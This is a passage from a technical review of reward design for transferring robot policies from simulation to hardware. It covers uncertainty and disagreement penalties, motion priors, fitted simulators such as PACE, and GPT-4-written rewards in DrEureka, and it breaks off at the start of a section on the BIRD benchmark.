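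NVIDIA's advice seems to contradict them, since it tells designers not to alter the simulation to make learning easier. But the same page also suggests starting with simplified physics and removing the simplifications as the policy improves. Apollo's second policy meets the stricter rule because it trained in the accurate simulator. However, its target motion came from a robot with unlimited torque, so Apollo's motors might be unable to follow that motion for a jump or a sprint.

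## Penalties that do not name a particular exploit

Every penalty described so far applies to a quantity a designer chose, such as torque or foot slip. A more general approach penalizes a policy wherever the simulator is unreliable, so designers don't have to list the bad motions. Measuring the simulator's error directly requires the real robot, so they use substitutes, such as disagreement between simulators or distance from recorded motion.

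### Disagreement between randomized simulators

Domain randomization trains a policy on its average performance across many simulators and ignores how much their predictions differ. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, turn that difference into a penalty. The designer first defines a cost c for unsafe behaviour and a limit d on the total cost. Each training step then works as follows:

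1. A simulator with randomly drawn parameters carries out the policy's command and moves the robot forward.
2. Several other randomized copies of the simulator start from the same state, apply the same command and predict the next state.
3. The software calculates how much these n predictions vary for each component j of the state, such as a joint angle, and adds up the variances: v = Σ_j Var(s_{1,j}, …, s_{n,j})
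4. It adds the result to the cost, with a weight λ: c̃ = c + λv

A constrained learning algorithm maximizes the task return while keeping the total of c̃ at or below the safety limit d. The policy adds to this total whenever it enters a state where the simulators disagree. In simulated tests, eight copies were enough to keep policies within the limit, and using 32 barely slowed training.

The method's safety guarantee starts from an inequality:

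C_real ≤ C_sim + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D

C_real and C_sim are the policy's expected total costs on the robot and in simulation. D is the average distance between the next state in simulation and the next state in reality. L bounds how much a small difference in state can change the future cost. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, and when γ is 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99. If λv is at least as large as the corresponding error term for every state and command, a policy that stays within the limit in simulation also stays within it on the robot.

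Because D is unknown without data from the robot, v has to stand in for it. The proof that it can do so assumes that states stay within a bounded range, that the predictions always vary at least a little, and that the robot behaves much like the randomized simulators taken together. Then, with high probability,

D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ε limits the mismatch between the robot and the simulators. The ε term is separate from disagreement, so the guarantee depends on the designer choosing a realistic family of simulators. It also covers only the cost that the designer defined.

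#### Results on a quadruped and a race car

In experiments on a real Unitree Go1, the cost was 1 for every step in which any joint passed 75% of its limit, because large joint movements can make the legs hit each other. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization satisfied the constraint in simulation but violated it on the robot. Policies trained with SPiDR satisfied it in both, and their rewards dropped about as much in transfer as those of the policies trained with ordinary domain randomization. The pattern was the same with a second learning algorithm.

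The other robot was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Ordinary policies again stayed within the limit in simulation but broke it on the real car, and they often overshot the target. SPiDR's policies drove more slowly, stayed within the limit and earned more reward.

These policies needed no further training on the robots, but choosing the weight λ did involve the hardware. The procedure As and colleagues recommend is to start with a large weight on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the starting weight is large enough, the first run is already safe, and later runs improve performance.

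#### How the choice of parameters shapes the penalty

The designer must still decide which simulator parameters to vary, and this determines which motions the penalty discourages. Suppose that only the motor strength k varies, and that a command a produces a torque ka on a joint with inertia I. After a time step Δt, the variance of the joint's predicted velocity is

(Δt / I)² · Var(k) · a²

In this case, disagreement is the usual penalty on squared commands. In the cart-pole simulation by As and colleagues, disagreement generally grew with the size of the command. Unlike a hand-written command penalty, it also depended on the pole's position, and it was highest near upright, where a small difference in force can decide which way the pole falls.

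### Uncertainty penalties in learned simulators

A learned simulator has no friction or mass setting to vary, so designers can instead train several networks on the same recordings. The networks' predictions tend to differ more in situations the recordings don't cover well, so the size of the difference gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

Two methods from 2020 introduced penalties of this kind for policies trained only on recorded data. *MOPO* replaces the reward r with

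r̃ = r − λu

where u estimates the simulator's error for the current state and command. Let U be the total of u that a policy accumulates in simulation, and suppose that a policy's simulated return S and real return R never differ by more than λU. If training picks policy P, then for any other policy Q,

R(P) ≥ S(P) − λU(P) ≥ S(Q) − λU(Q) ≥ R(Q) − 2λU(Q)

The first and last steps use the assumed limit on the error, and the middle step holds because P has the highest penalized return. So P can be much worse than Q only if Q relies on motions for which the simulator's uncertainty is high.

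In practice, no known estimate is guaranteed to be at least as large as the error. *MOPO* uses the largest uncertainty that any of its networks predicts for its own output, and the user chooses λ.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method treats a state and command as unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, and the simulated robot enters a permanent "halt" state with a large negative reward. This ends the attempt, whereas a gradual penalty lets a policy pass briefly through unfamiliar states and return. With either method, the designer must supply recordings and a weight or threshold.

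#### A learned simulator for ANYmal

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied the *MOPO* formula to the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The learned simulator has five predictors, and the penalty is the variance of their predictions. Li, Krause and Hutter trained policies with several penalty weights and tested them outside the learned simulator.

| Weight λ | Result |
|---|---|
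| 0.5 or less | High reward in the learned simulator, but collisions or failure to walk in the test |
| 1.0 | Steady walking |
| 2.0 or more | Standing still or making small, ineffective movements |

The uncertainty weight can be too high or too low, like the weights on torque and action rate. Halving or doubling a good uncertainty weight was enough to spoil the result.

A policy trained with this method also walked on a real ANYmal D. The robot collected about an hour of its own walking data, or 180,000 time steps, with little human help. Training on this data alone was not fully stable, partly because the data lacked labels for contact with the ground. Li, Krause and Hutter recommend adding labeled data from a physics simulator, which brings back some of the dependence on a simulator that the method was meant to remove.

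### An audit of the ANYmal simulator

Singh examined this system in an audit completed in November 2026. The public recording contains 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated trotting, with no falls. Singh used it to train new versions of the simulator, at first with a single predictor and no uncertainty penalty. Policies from these first versions almost never fell in the learned simulator but always fell in the physics model.

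The policies' scores inside the simulators did not show which ones would fall in physics episodes. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt versions earned imagined returns of 3.8 to 5.1. The policy trained in the original researchers' released simulator earned only 2.1, yet it fell in only 10% of its physics episodes. Even when given the true history of a robot about to fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The recording also covered few of the situations that the policies had to handle, since only 12.8% of the speed and turning commands used in training were close to a recorded one.

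Adding five predictors and an uncertainty penalty did not solve the problem, since one policy then stood still and another always fell. This simulator predicted a fall by about the 17th step of every episode, which was the opposite of the earlier versions' fault.

Singh next generated 6 million steps of more varied data, including random motion, but policies trained in the new simulator still did not walk. This is weak evidence against uncertainty penalties in general, because Singh later found that the new simulators had used unsuitable scaling and too little training. The released simulator also used the penalty, and it produced policies that walked, though they often fell. All the tests used one robot, one gait and a hand-built physics model, and none used hardware.

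#### Why the uncertainty was too small

The predictors' disagreement ranked errors well but underestimated their size. In the released simulator, the rank correlation between disagreement and true error was 0.90 after 100 simulated steps (1 is a perfect ranking). But the predicted range that should have contained 68% of outcomes contained only 4.6%. The table shows how many times larger the disagreement would have to be to cover 68%.

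| Simulated steps | Required multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 368 | 42 |

A larger weight could correct a constant shortfall, but the shortfall here grows almost fivefold over the 100 steps used in policy training, so a weight that suits the first step is too low for the last.

One reason for the shortfall is that the five predictors share 89% of their parameters and the same internal memory, so they often make the same mistake. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated after 100 steps but still far too confident.

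The uncertainty that each predictor reports for itself, which is the kind *MOPO* uses, was even less useful here. Training compared a random sample from each prediction with the recorded value y. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average squared error is

(μ − y)² + σ²

Setting the predicted standard deviation σ to zero always gives the lowest error, however noisy the data are. After one step, the released predictors' standard deviations were 1,827 times smaller than their errors. Singh showed that a different training formula keeps σ from collapsing to zero, but the resulting estimate was nearly the same for every input.

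Disagreement was more useful as a test of the simulator. Singh took a policy already known to walk, ran it in 19 related versions of the simulator, and measured how much the predictors disagreed. Ranking the versions by disagreement closely matched how well new policies trained in them walked, whereas ranking them by prediction error eight steps ahead gave a partly reversed order. The test needs a trusted policy, which a designer starting on a new task doesn't have.

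### Closeness to recorded motion

Rewarding a robot for moving like recorded people or animals can also discourage exploits. The recorded motion obeyed real physics, so a robot that moves similarly is less likely to depend on a simulator error. DeepMimic, an early system for simulated characters, rewarded them for following a recording closely. An *adversarial motion prior* instead rewards motion that resembles the recordings in general, without requiring the robot to copy any particular one.

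The prior is a second network, called a discriminator, that learns to distinguish the policy's motion from the recordings. It receives two consecutive states and outputs a score D. In *DAMP*, the humanoid system that also uses a Lipschitz penalty, training adjusts the discriminator to minimize

½ E_rec[(D − ½)²] + ½ E_pol[(D + ½)²]

plus a term that keeps training stable. E_rec is the average over recorded motion and E_pol the average over the policy's motion. Let p_rec and p_pol be how often a particular pair of states occurs in each. Without the stabilizing term, the best score is

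D = ½ (p_rec − p_pol) / (p_rec + p_pol)

A pair that occurs only in the policy's motion scores −½, and a pair that is equally common in both scores 0. The policy's reward combines the task with a style reward based on this score:

r = α r_task + β r_style

The style reward is meant to increase as the motion becomes more like the recordings. The formula printed in *DAMP* does the opposite, probably because of a misprint. If the recordings contain no rapid foot tapping, a policy that taps its feet loses style reward even though nobody listed tapping as a fault.

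*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) proposed replacing a long list of reward terms with such a prior. *DAMP* keeps a long list and adds the prior to it. Its policy walked over rough terrain on the Noetix N2, a real humanoid 1.2 metres tall. In simulation, removing the prior made the robot less stable on difficult ground, but removing the part of the method that filters noise from the sensor readings did more harm. Both tests kept the other reward terms, so they don't show whether the prior could replace them.

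#### Motion tracking

*BeyondMimic*, the system by Liao and colleagues whose humanoid performs cartwheels and jumping spins, uses motion tracking. A typical tracking reward is

exp(−e² / σ²)

where e is the distance from the reference motion at that moment and σ sets how much deviation is acceptable. This excludes many gross exploits, because a robot that slides along the floor or taps its feet is far from a recorded walk.

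Tracking is much less effective against small, fast shaking. If σ is 0.3 radians, a joint that is 0.02 radians off its target loses only about 0.4% of this reward, whether the error is steady or changes direction 20 times a second. This helps explain why the imitated backflip in the tests by Xie and colleagues had so much fast motion when they used no smoothness penalty.

A motion that resembles a recording can also require unrealistic forces. A simulated robot can follow a human jump using more torque than its real motors can produce, and neither the tracking reward nor a discriminator that receives only body movements would penalize this. Differences in contact can cause a similar failure. One of the getting-up policies by He, Dong and colleagues followed its reference motion well in simulation but failed on real ground, possibly because the contacts differed.

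The designer must supply suitable recordings and adapt them to the robot's proportions. *DAMP* notes that motion priors depend on high-quality demonstrations and often generalize poorly beyond them.

### Hand-written penalties that remained

All four robot systems in the table below still had some ordinary penalties in their rewards.

| System | Robot | Hand-written penalties |
|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Race car | Command size, action rate |
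| Li, Krause and Hutter | ANYmal D | Torque, joint acceleration, action rate, vertical velocity, roll and pitch rates, body tilt, knee contact |
| *DAMP* | Noetix N2 | Foot slip, foot force, joint acceleration, energy, second-order action difference, collisions, joint-angle and joint-velocity limits |
| Liao and colleagues | Humanoid | Joint limits, action rate |

The ANYmal experiments show that a general penalty can add protection to such a list. Policies trained with all seven ordinary penalties still exploited the learned simulator when the uncertainty weight was too small. None of the results described here shows that a general penalty would be enough without the list.

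### Errors that every simulator shares

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the simulators make. In an example that As and colleagues use to show how domain randomization can fail, a robot chooses between two commands. With one possible set of numbers, the probabilities of reaching an unsafe state are:

| Command | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 60% | 70% |
| Safer | 50% | 60% |

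The safety limit allows a 60% chance of reaching the unsafe state, which also brings the reward, so training picks the riskier command. Because the simulators are identical, their predictions vary only by chance. The two possible outcomes are one unit apart, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the riskier command and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the safer one. This makes the disagreement penalty slightly higher for the safer command. The penalty can still tighten the budget for both commands, but it does not single out the riskier one.

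The robotic fish is a more physical example. Its crude water model computed the same thrust for a large, slow stroke and a small, fast flutter. Varying the fluid coefficients would change both thrusts by the same amount, so the simulators' thrust estimates would vary as much for the stroke as for the flutter, and no penalty weight could separate the two. The designers could exclude most of the flutter with a frequency ceiling because they knew the range of their measurements.

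The mathematical guarantee has the same gap. It measures the mismatch ε with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the robot can reach states that the simulators never produce. If the motor responds instantly in every simulator but lags on the real robot, the guarantee's assumption may be false.

The penalty can still work despite a shared error. In one simulated test, the race car trained without any model of tyre forces and then drove in a simulator that included them. SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within the safety limit. Its penalty probably favoured slower driving, which also makes tyre forces less important, but a designer can't count on such a coincidence in every task.

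Simulators built by different teams may share fewer errors than randomized copies of one simulator. The joint-angle policies that Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained for a quadruped often failed in a second simulator, which showed that they relied on the first. But if both simulators model the ground as rigid, for example, a motion can work in both and still fail on soft soil.

#### Data for a new task

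Learned simulators and motion priors need data that resembles the new task in some way, but not necessarily recordings of that task. *MOPO* used recordings of a simulated two-legged runner to train it to jump. *MOPO* scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for a similar method without the uncertainty penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. In another test, a four-legged robot had to learn to run at an angle from recordings of running straight ahead. The scores were 2,531 with the penalty, 14 without it and 2,312 for the best recording.

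Those recordings came from whole training runs, so they included clumsy early attempts as well as skilled movement, whereas Singh's recording contained only successful walking. Li, Krause and Hutter likewise found that data from various stages of training worked at least as well as data from a finished policy. Collecting such varied data on hardware means letting a real robot move badly and sometimes fall. Clumsy data would be unsuitable for a motion prior because it would teach the discriminator to accept clumsy motion.

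Comparing predictions with the real robot's behavior can reveal an error that every model shares. *Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023) did this while training a real Go1 to walk without a simulator. The method penalizes commands outside a range that gradually widens. When a learned model's prediction differs too much from what the robot does, the software cuts the range to 90% of its current size and then lets it grow again. The robot learned to walk within minutes and later coped with a slope, thick grass and a foam mattress. But the software could measure the error only after the robot had carried out an unfamiliar motion, and the designers still chose the limits and the error threshold. They also filtered the commands and penalized abrupt changes in torque.

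## How much of the protection depends on designers knowing the exploits

Even the systems with general penalties kept some hand-written ones, such as a penalty on action rate. A designer can arrive at a penalty or limit of this kind in three ways:

| Source | What the designer knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General physics | Every motor has limited torque, speed and bandwidth | Penalties on squared torque and action rate |
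| A known simulator error | Where this particular simulator is wrong | The robotic fish's frequency ceiling, which matched the range of the water measurements |
| Repair | What an earlier policy did wrong | The large joint-limit weight in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, chosen after earlier policies had hit the limits |

Penalties based on general physics or known simulator errors count as foresight, because the designer can write them before training anything. A repair comes only after a policy has misbehaved. A fault that shows up in simulation takes only another training run to repair, but one that shows up only on hardware can damage the robot first. Xu and Tran added their filter after the cart's plastic wheels had broken, and Kang and colleagues limited the load on the ankle after a gear had broken.

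A penalty's formula doesn't show why its designers added it. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz strengthened their joint-limit penalty to fix a fault, while *Agile But Safe* gives simulation error as the reason for its own limits, which make up three of its 11 terms. Once one group has published a penalty, the next can include it from the start without ever seeing the fault. For walking robots, some penalties that seem to anticipate exploits probably began as fixes for faults that other groups had found.

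### Repairs need a robot that survives

Small, cheap robots are practical to repair. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes teaching a humanoid robot, 51 centimetres tall and weighing 3.5 kilograms, to play one-against-one football. The researchers tried a wide range of prototype policies on the real robots and modified the robots to withstand them. They added bumpers to the front and back, replaced forearms that snagged on the robot's own cables, and altered the hips to reduce breakages. Rubber tiles covered the pitch. Even so, the hip joints came loose and the joint sensors lost their calibration, so the robots needed regular maintenance.

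The trained policy transferred zero-shot. When the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts on hardware and 35 of 50 in simulation. Hardware trials can still inform the design of a policy that transfers zero-shot. The reward included a penalty on knee torque to prevent gaits that could damage the robot, and Haarnoja and colleagues set the reward weights through an extensive search.

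The simulator treated the motors as ideal. A first-order filter on the commands, with a cutoff of about 1.4 hertz, removed most fast shaking but couldn't correct every motor error. Battery charge affected the robot's behaviour so much that the robot could play for only five to ten minutes at a time.

This approach is much more expensive with larger robots. A robot scaled to twice the height has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy.

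A failure also has to be informative. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a simulator until its motion matches recordings from the real robot. In tests on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, the original policy fell over whenever it had to walk backwards. The recordings therefore contained no backward walking, and the method found no simulator settings that reproduced the fall. Falls are hard to reproduce partly because a robot can fall in many ways once it loses its balance. Training episodes also end soon after a fall begins, so the policy has little practice in such states and its commands there are erratic. The researchers conclude that the method works only if the first transfer to the real robot already partly succeeds.

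Even a successful repair may not carry over to other tasks. The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) discusses networks that learn from real data to correct a simulator. It finds that safety concerns limit the collection of this data, and that the corrections often fail outside the conditions in which engineers recorded the data.

### PACE: a fitted simulator and four reward terms

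If designers needed to foresee many exploits, a short and general reward should fail. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, report one that works. They criticize the common practice of adjusting the reward again and again after the real robot misbehaves. Their method, PACE, corrects the simulator instead:

1. With the robot's body fixed in the air, the motors move all the joints in waves of rising frequency, typically for 20 to 40 seconds, while the software records the joint angles.
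2. In simulation, 4,096 copies of the robot repeat the same commands. Each copy has different values for the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of every joint, and for one delay shared by the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints therefore has 49 unknown numbers.
3. An evolutionary search adjusts these numbers until the simulated joint angles match the recorded ones, which takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.
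4. The policy trains in the fitted simulator. Ground friction, terrain and random pushes vary, but the robot's own physical parameters don't.

Bjelonic and colleagues used a reward with four terms: following the commanded velocity, energy use, collisions, and the speed of the feet at landing. They gave these terms the same weights for three four-legged robots with masses between 4 and 53 kilograms, except that the energy weight was eight times as large for the lightest robot.

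The reward has four terms, but many papers would list them as eight. The velocity term covers both movement and turning. The energy term adds up the heat in the motors, the mechanical power, and the power spent against gravity. The collision term also covers joint limits. Still, the reward has no penalties on action rate, joint acceleration, foot slip or posture.

To test how much the fitting mattered, Bjelonic and colleagues trained three policies for the 53-kilogram ANYmal with identical rewards. One used a simulator with no motor model. On the real robot, this policy could turn on the spot but failed within about three seconds of starting to walk forwards, and a crane caught the robot. The policy trained with PACE walked at about 0.85 metres a second when commanded to walk at 1. So did the third policy, which was trained with an older motor model that had needed more data and torque sensors.

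The four terms worked only when the simulated motors were accurate, so measurement prevented much of the unrealistic behavior that other designers use penalties to prevent. The designers had to decide which physical effects to include, but they didn't have to predict particular exploits.

Training can still produce unrealistic behaviour when the simulator omits a physical effect. A policy for fast running reached about 4 metres a second in simulation but only about 3 on the real ANYmal, because the battery could supply no more than 32 amperes. In this case the robot ran slower but did not break. Bjelonic and colleagues plan to add electrical limits to the fit.

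The recordings also leave out contact with the ground, since the legs hang in the air. Two of the three penalties partly make up for this by discouraging collisions and hard landings. The recordings don't include fast shaking either, because the ANYmal's structure limited the waves to 2 hertz. That is enough for walking at 1 metre a second but well below the frequency of a typical shaking exploit. The energy penalty discourages shaking, and soft joints reduce its size. In a test of one heavily loaded hip motor from another of the robots, with the gains used for walking, the joint moved only about a fifth as far as its target at 10 hertz.

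### The 15-minute humanoid recipe

Seo and colleagues at Amazon also used a short reward, training the G1 and T1 humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card. They note that humanoid rewards often have 20 or more terms, but theirs has fewer than ten because they added a term only when they found it necessary. The reward is nearly the same for both robots and for three learning algorithms.

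The two systems depend on different kinds of help:

| | PACE | 15-minute recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Energy, collisions and joint limits, landing speed | Deviation from a default pose, torso tilt, misaligned or crossing feet, action rate |
| Varied in training | Pushes, ground friction, terrain | Pushes, ground friction, terrain, delay, controller gains, mass; centre of mass for the G1 |
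| Special measurements | About 20 seconds of joint motion | None described |
| Other restrictions | A rule that removes any torque towards a joint's hard limit | Bounds on commands, mirrored training data, and an end to the episode if anything but a foot touches the ground |

Both systems also raise some of their penalties gradually during training.

Only the action-rate penalty in the Amazon reward comes from the general physics of motors. Most of the other terms describe a normal walk, with an upright torso, parallel feet that don't cross, and a set foot height during each swing. These terms fit none of the three sources well. They require the designer to know what a good solution looks like, but not how the simulator is wrong. A robot that crawls, shuffles or drags a knee loses reward even if nobody foresaw that behaviour.

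The recipe is therefore good evidence that designers of walking humanoids no longer need a long list of specific faults. It is weaker evidence about each reward term, because Seo and colleagues tested changes to the learning algorithm rather than to the reward. They also show policies running on real robots but do not report success rates.

The recipe also doesn't remove the need to correct the simulator after deployment. Seo and colleagues describe transfer as a cycle of deploying a policy, finding a mismatch, correcting the simulator and retraining until the policy is reliable. Training in 15 minutes instead of several hours shortens each cycle, but a fall is still just as damaging.

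### Rewards written by a language model

Researchers can have a language model write the reward and test what happens when they give it less advice. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write reward functions as code for a Unitree Go1 robot that had to run at 2 metres a second. The software trains a policy with each candidate reward, measures its speed in simulation, and returns the results to GPT-4, which writes better candidates.

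On its own, this search tends to select rewards without penalties, because a policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. Ma and colleagues therefore added safety instructions to the prompt. They also had GPT-4 choose how much to vary friction, mass and other parameters during training. To guide that choice, they first changed one parameter at a time and recorded the range over which an initial policy still ran. GPT-4 then proposed 16 sets of narrower ranges.

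They tested the policies on a real 5-metre track:

| Reward | Randomization | Average real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instructions | None | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Designed by people | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | GPT-4, average of 16 sets | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | GPT-4, best of 16 sets | 1.83 |
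| Designed by people | Designed by people | 1.32 |

The average of 1.66 is a fairer measure of the full method than the best result, because Ma and colleagues could identify the best set only by running all 16 on the robot. The comparison with the human design is also inexact, since that policy was trained to follow a range of speeds and its results varied widely.

The first two rows show the effect of the safety instructions alone, since neither policy had randomization. The order was reversed in simulation, where the policy trained without the instructions ran at 1.83 metres a second and the other at 1.70. The faster policy dragged a hip and three feet along the ground, and on the real track it fell face-first at the starting line.

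#### What the instructions contained

The instructions were more than a general request for safety. They told GPT-4 to keep the torso upright at a height of about 0.34 metres, move the legs smoothly, avoid the joint limits and minimize the action rate. GPT-4 turned this list into a product:

r = e^(−|v − 2|) · e^(−5|z − 0.34|) · e^(−5g) · J · e^(−0.1‖Δa‖)

Here v is the forward speed, z is the height of the torso, g measures its tilt, and Δa is the change in the command. J is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, speed can't make up for bad posture. A robot whose torso is 10 centimetres too low loses 39% of its reward at any speed.

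The reward written without the instructions was a sum:

r = e^(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25‖Δa‖ − 0.25‖ω‖

where ω is the body's rate of rotation. GPT-4 had included a smoothness penalty without being told to, probably because such penalties are common in published rewards. So the failed policy already had a penalty based on general physics. What its reward lacked was any term for height, tilt or joint limits, which meant that dragging a hip cost nothing as long as the motion was smooth.

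In this experiment, people supplied most of the knowledge about what to penalize, and GPT-4 supplied the formulas and weights. The result doesn't show which instruction mattered most, because the two rewards differ in several terms and in how they combine them. Each condition also ended with a single reward, so the researchers repeated the policy training but not the reward writing. Ma and colleagues never combined the uninstructed reward with randomization, which might have prevented some of the failure.

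#### The same reward with unsuitable randomization

Ma and colleagues also kept the successful reward and gave GPT-4 less information about randomization. In one test it received only the names of the parameters, and in another it received very wide ranges, including changes in gravity large enough to cancel it. In each test, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. The average speeds across all 16 policies were 0.09 and 0.08 metres a second, which imply that the one remaining policy in each test ran at about 1.4 and 1.3 metres a second.

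The same penalties can therefore produce a safe gait in one simulator and violent motion in another. The failures may not have been exploits, since training was difficult with these ranges and the policies may have learned poorly. Either way, the reward's smoothness and joint-limit terms did not prevent dangerous commands.

Designers didn't need to know particular exploits to set the narrower ranges through simulated tests, which supports the view that software can replace some of their foresight. But the tests never used the real robot, so they couldn't reveal errors outside the listed parameters.

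#### A known fault in the simulator

Another experiment depended on knowing about a simulator error. A robot hand had to rotate a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds, but the simulator sometimes wrongly reported extreme rotation speeds. The prompt therefore set a target of only about 0.25 radians a second, and the score used to choose between rewards stopped rising at that speed. Without this cap, the search could have favoured policies that triggered the false readings.

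On the real hand, the 16 policies turned the cube by 4.67 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for the human design. The best policy reached 9.39. The designers already knew about the false speed readings, which GPT-4 didn't discover, and limited both the prompt and the score accordingly.

### Balancing on a yoga ball

Ma and colleagues then chose a task with no ready-made reward, balancing a Go1 on a yoga ball. Their simulator couldn't model the ball faithfully and treated it as rigid, while the real one was hollow, bouncy and soft.

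GPT-4's final reward had four terms, which rewarded the robot for staying high enough and keeping its feet near the top of the ball, and penalized large commands and abrupt changes between them. In a laboratory, the real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, compared with 10.7 in simulation, where it faced random pushes and a wide range of conditions. A person held a leash level with the robot to keep it within a safe area without lifting it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot balanced for more than four minutes. It also coped with kicks to the ball and with a deflating ball.

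This is the strongest evidence in *DrEureka* that a policy can transfer despite a serious simulator error, but the designers had prepared for that error. Their prompt explained how the real ball differed from the simulated one, and GPT-4 responded by varying the ball's bounciness and friction widely. The designers also asked for penalties on jittery or fast commands that could burn out the motors, suggested a scale for any torque penalty, and used a motor model trained on data from a real robot. They ran no test without these aids.

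The error may also have been harmless. A soft ball flattens slightly under the robot, which could make it roll less easily than a rigid ball. If so, balancing was harder in the simulator than in reality, and the error gave the policy nothing to exploit.

### How trial and error shapes the reward

Surveys suggest that designers normally arrive at a reward by repairing earlier versions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 experts in reinforcement learning about their most recent reward function, and 92% had used trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars and reports how the rewards in eight of them were designed, which was by trial and error in every case. Neither survey focused on walking robots, but Bjelonic, Seo and their colleagues describe the same practice there.

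Booth and colleagues also tested how well 30 experts could specify a reward in advance. The experts trained a simulated agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its goal was to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. Even with no complicated physics to misjudge, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy did something else. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the agent can stay at the water and keep drinking.

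Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one training set-up. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions in a version of the same grid world. A reward that worked well with one learning algorithm or setting often worked badly with another, and the rewards' rankings were largely uncorrelated across them. A penalty weight found through repeated repairs may therefore stop working when a designer changes the algorithm. But in the 15-minute recipe, nearly the same reward worked with three algorithms.

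Experiments that remove one penalty at a time can exaggerate how necessary each penalty is. If designers tuned the other weights with that penalty in place, removing it can make the policy worse even when a different set of weights would have worked without it.

### What published transfers leave out

Papers usually report the policy that worked and seldom how many failed first. Suppose that each new reward has a probability p of producing a policy that transfers, and that a team keeps trying until one does. The average number of failures before the success is

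(1 − p) / p

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a team fails once on average before it succeeds when p is 0.5, and nine times when p is 0.1. Both teams may publish the same demonstration and the same list of penalties, although the second team learned far more from failures in making its list. A team whose robot never works may publish nothing.

This makes it impossible to tell how much foresight most successful transfers needed. Papers often omit more basic details too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten papers and found that only one fully specified its reward, time step, rule for ending an episode and weighting of future reward. Its researchers had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

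PACE offers somewhat better evidence because it applies one procedure to three main robots and ten others, including humanoids and robot hands. Its results are therefore less likely to reflect luck with one robot, although the detailed measurements cover only the main three.

Some papers do report failures. *DrEureka* includes the 15 dangerous policies in its averages. *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) gives real-world success rates for incomplete versions of a system in which a four-legged robot with an arm picks up objects and drops them in a basket. A version without the reward for pulling the arm back after a grasp did worse than the full system in simulation, because the camera kept pointing at the ground and the robot had trouble finding the basket. The gap was larger on the real robot, where play in the motors made the outstretched arm shake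 and the shoulder motors often overloaded. The reward helped the robot search, but it also kept the arm out of a posture that the simulator modelled badly. Without the hardware test, a reader could have assumed that the reward only helped with the task.

Singh's audit of the learned ANYmal simulators has the most complete record of failures among these papers. It lists the simulators that failed and nine claims that Singh withdrew after later checks. He wrote many of the rules for judging a result before running the test, but he kept them in his own version-control system, so readers have to trust him about the dates. A similar log from a hardware project could show which penalties the designers wrote in advance and which they added after a robot fell or broke.

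## Tasks where designers cannot list or see the exploits

Most of the evidence that penalties and repairs work comes from walking robots, and designers have unusual advantages with walking. They understand most of the physics and can measure a robot's motors in under a minute. Failures are usually obvious, because the robot falls, shakes or drags a leg. A trial on a small robot takes minutes and seldom does serious damage. Decades of research into how animals and machines walk also show designers roughly what a good gait looks like.

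Other tasks lack one or more of these advantages:

| Task | What makes exploits harder to list or see |
|---|---|
| Caring for a patient | Video doesn't show contact force, and a trial could injure someone |
| Arranging solar panels in three dimensions | Few people know what a good design looks like, and building one is slow |
| Putting objects into containers | The simulator's error lasts a few thousandths of a second |
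| Writing computer programs | Each task has its own rules, and a false solution can resemble a real one |

Even defining success can be hard. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that write programs for robots and laboratories. They note that an instruction to open a drawer usually doesn't say how far. They cite an analysis in which about a quarter of failed robot trials involved a success condition that the instruction had left out or contradicted.

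### High scores for unnatural movement

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) studies systems that, like DrEureka, use a language model to write and revise reward functions. Its benchmark, BIRD, compares such systems on the same simulated tasks. A typical search trains eight policies in each of five rounds.

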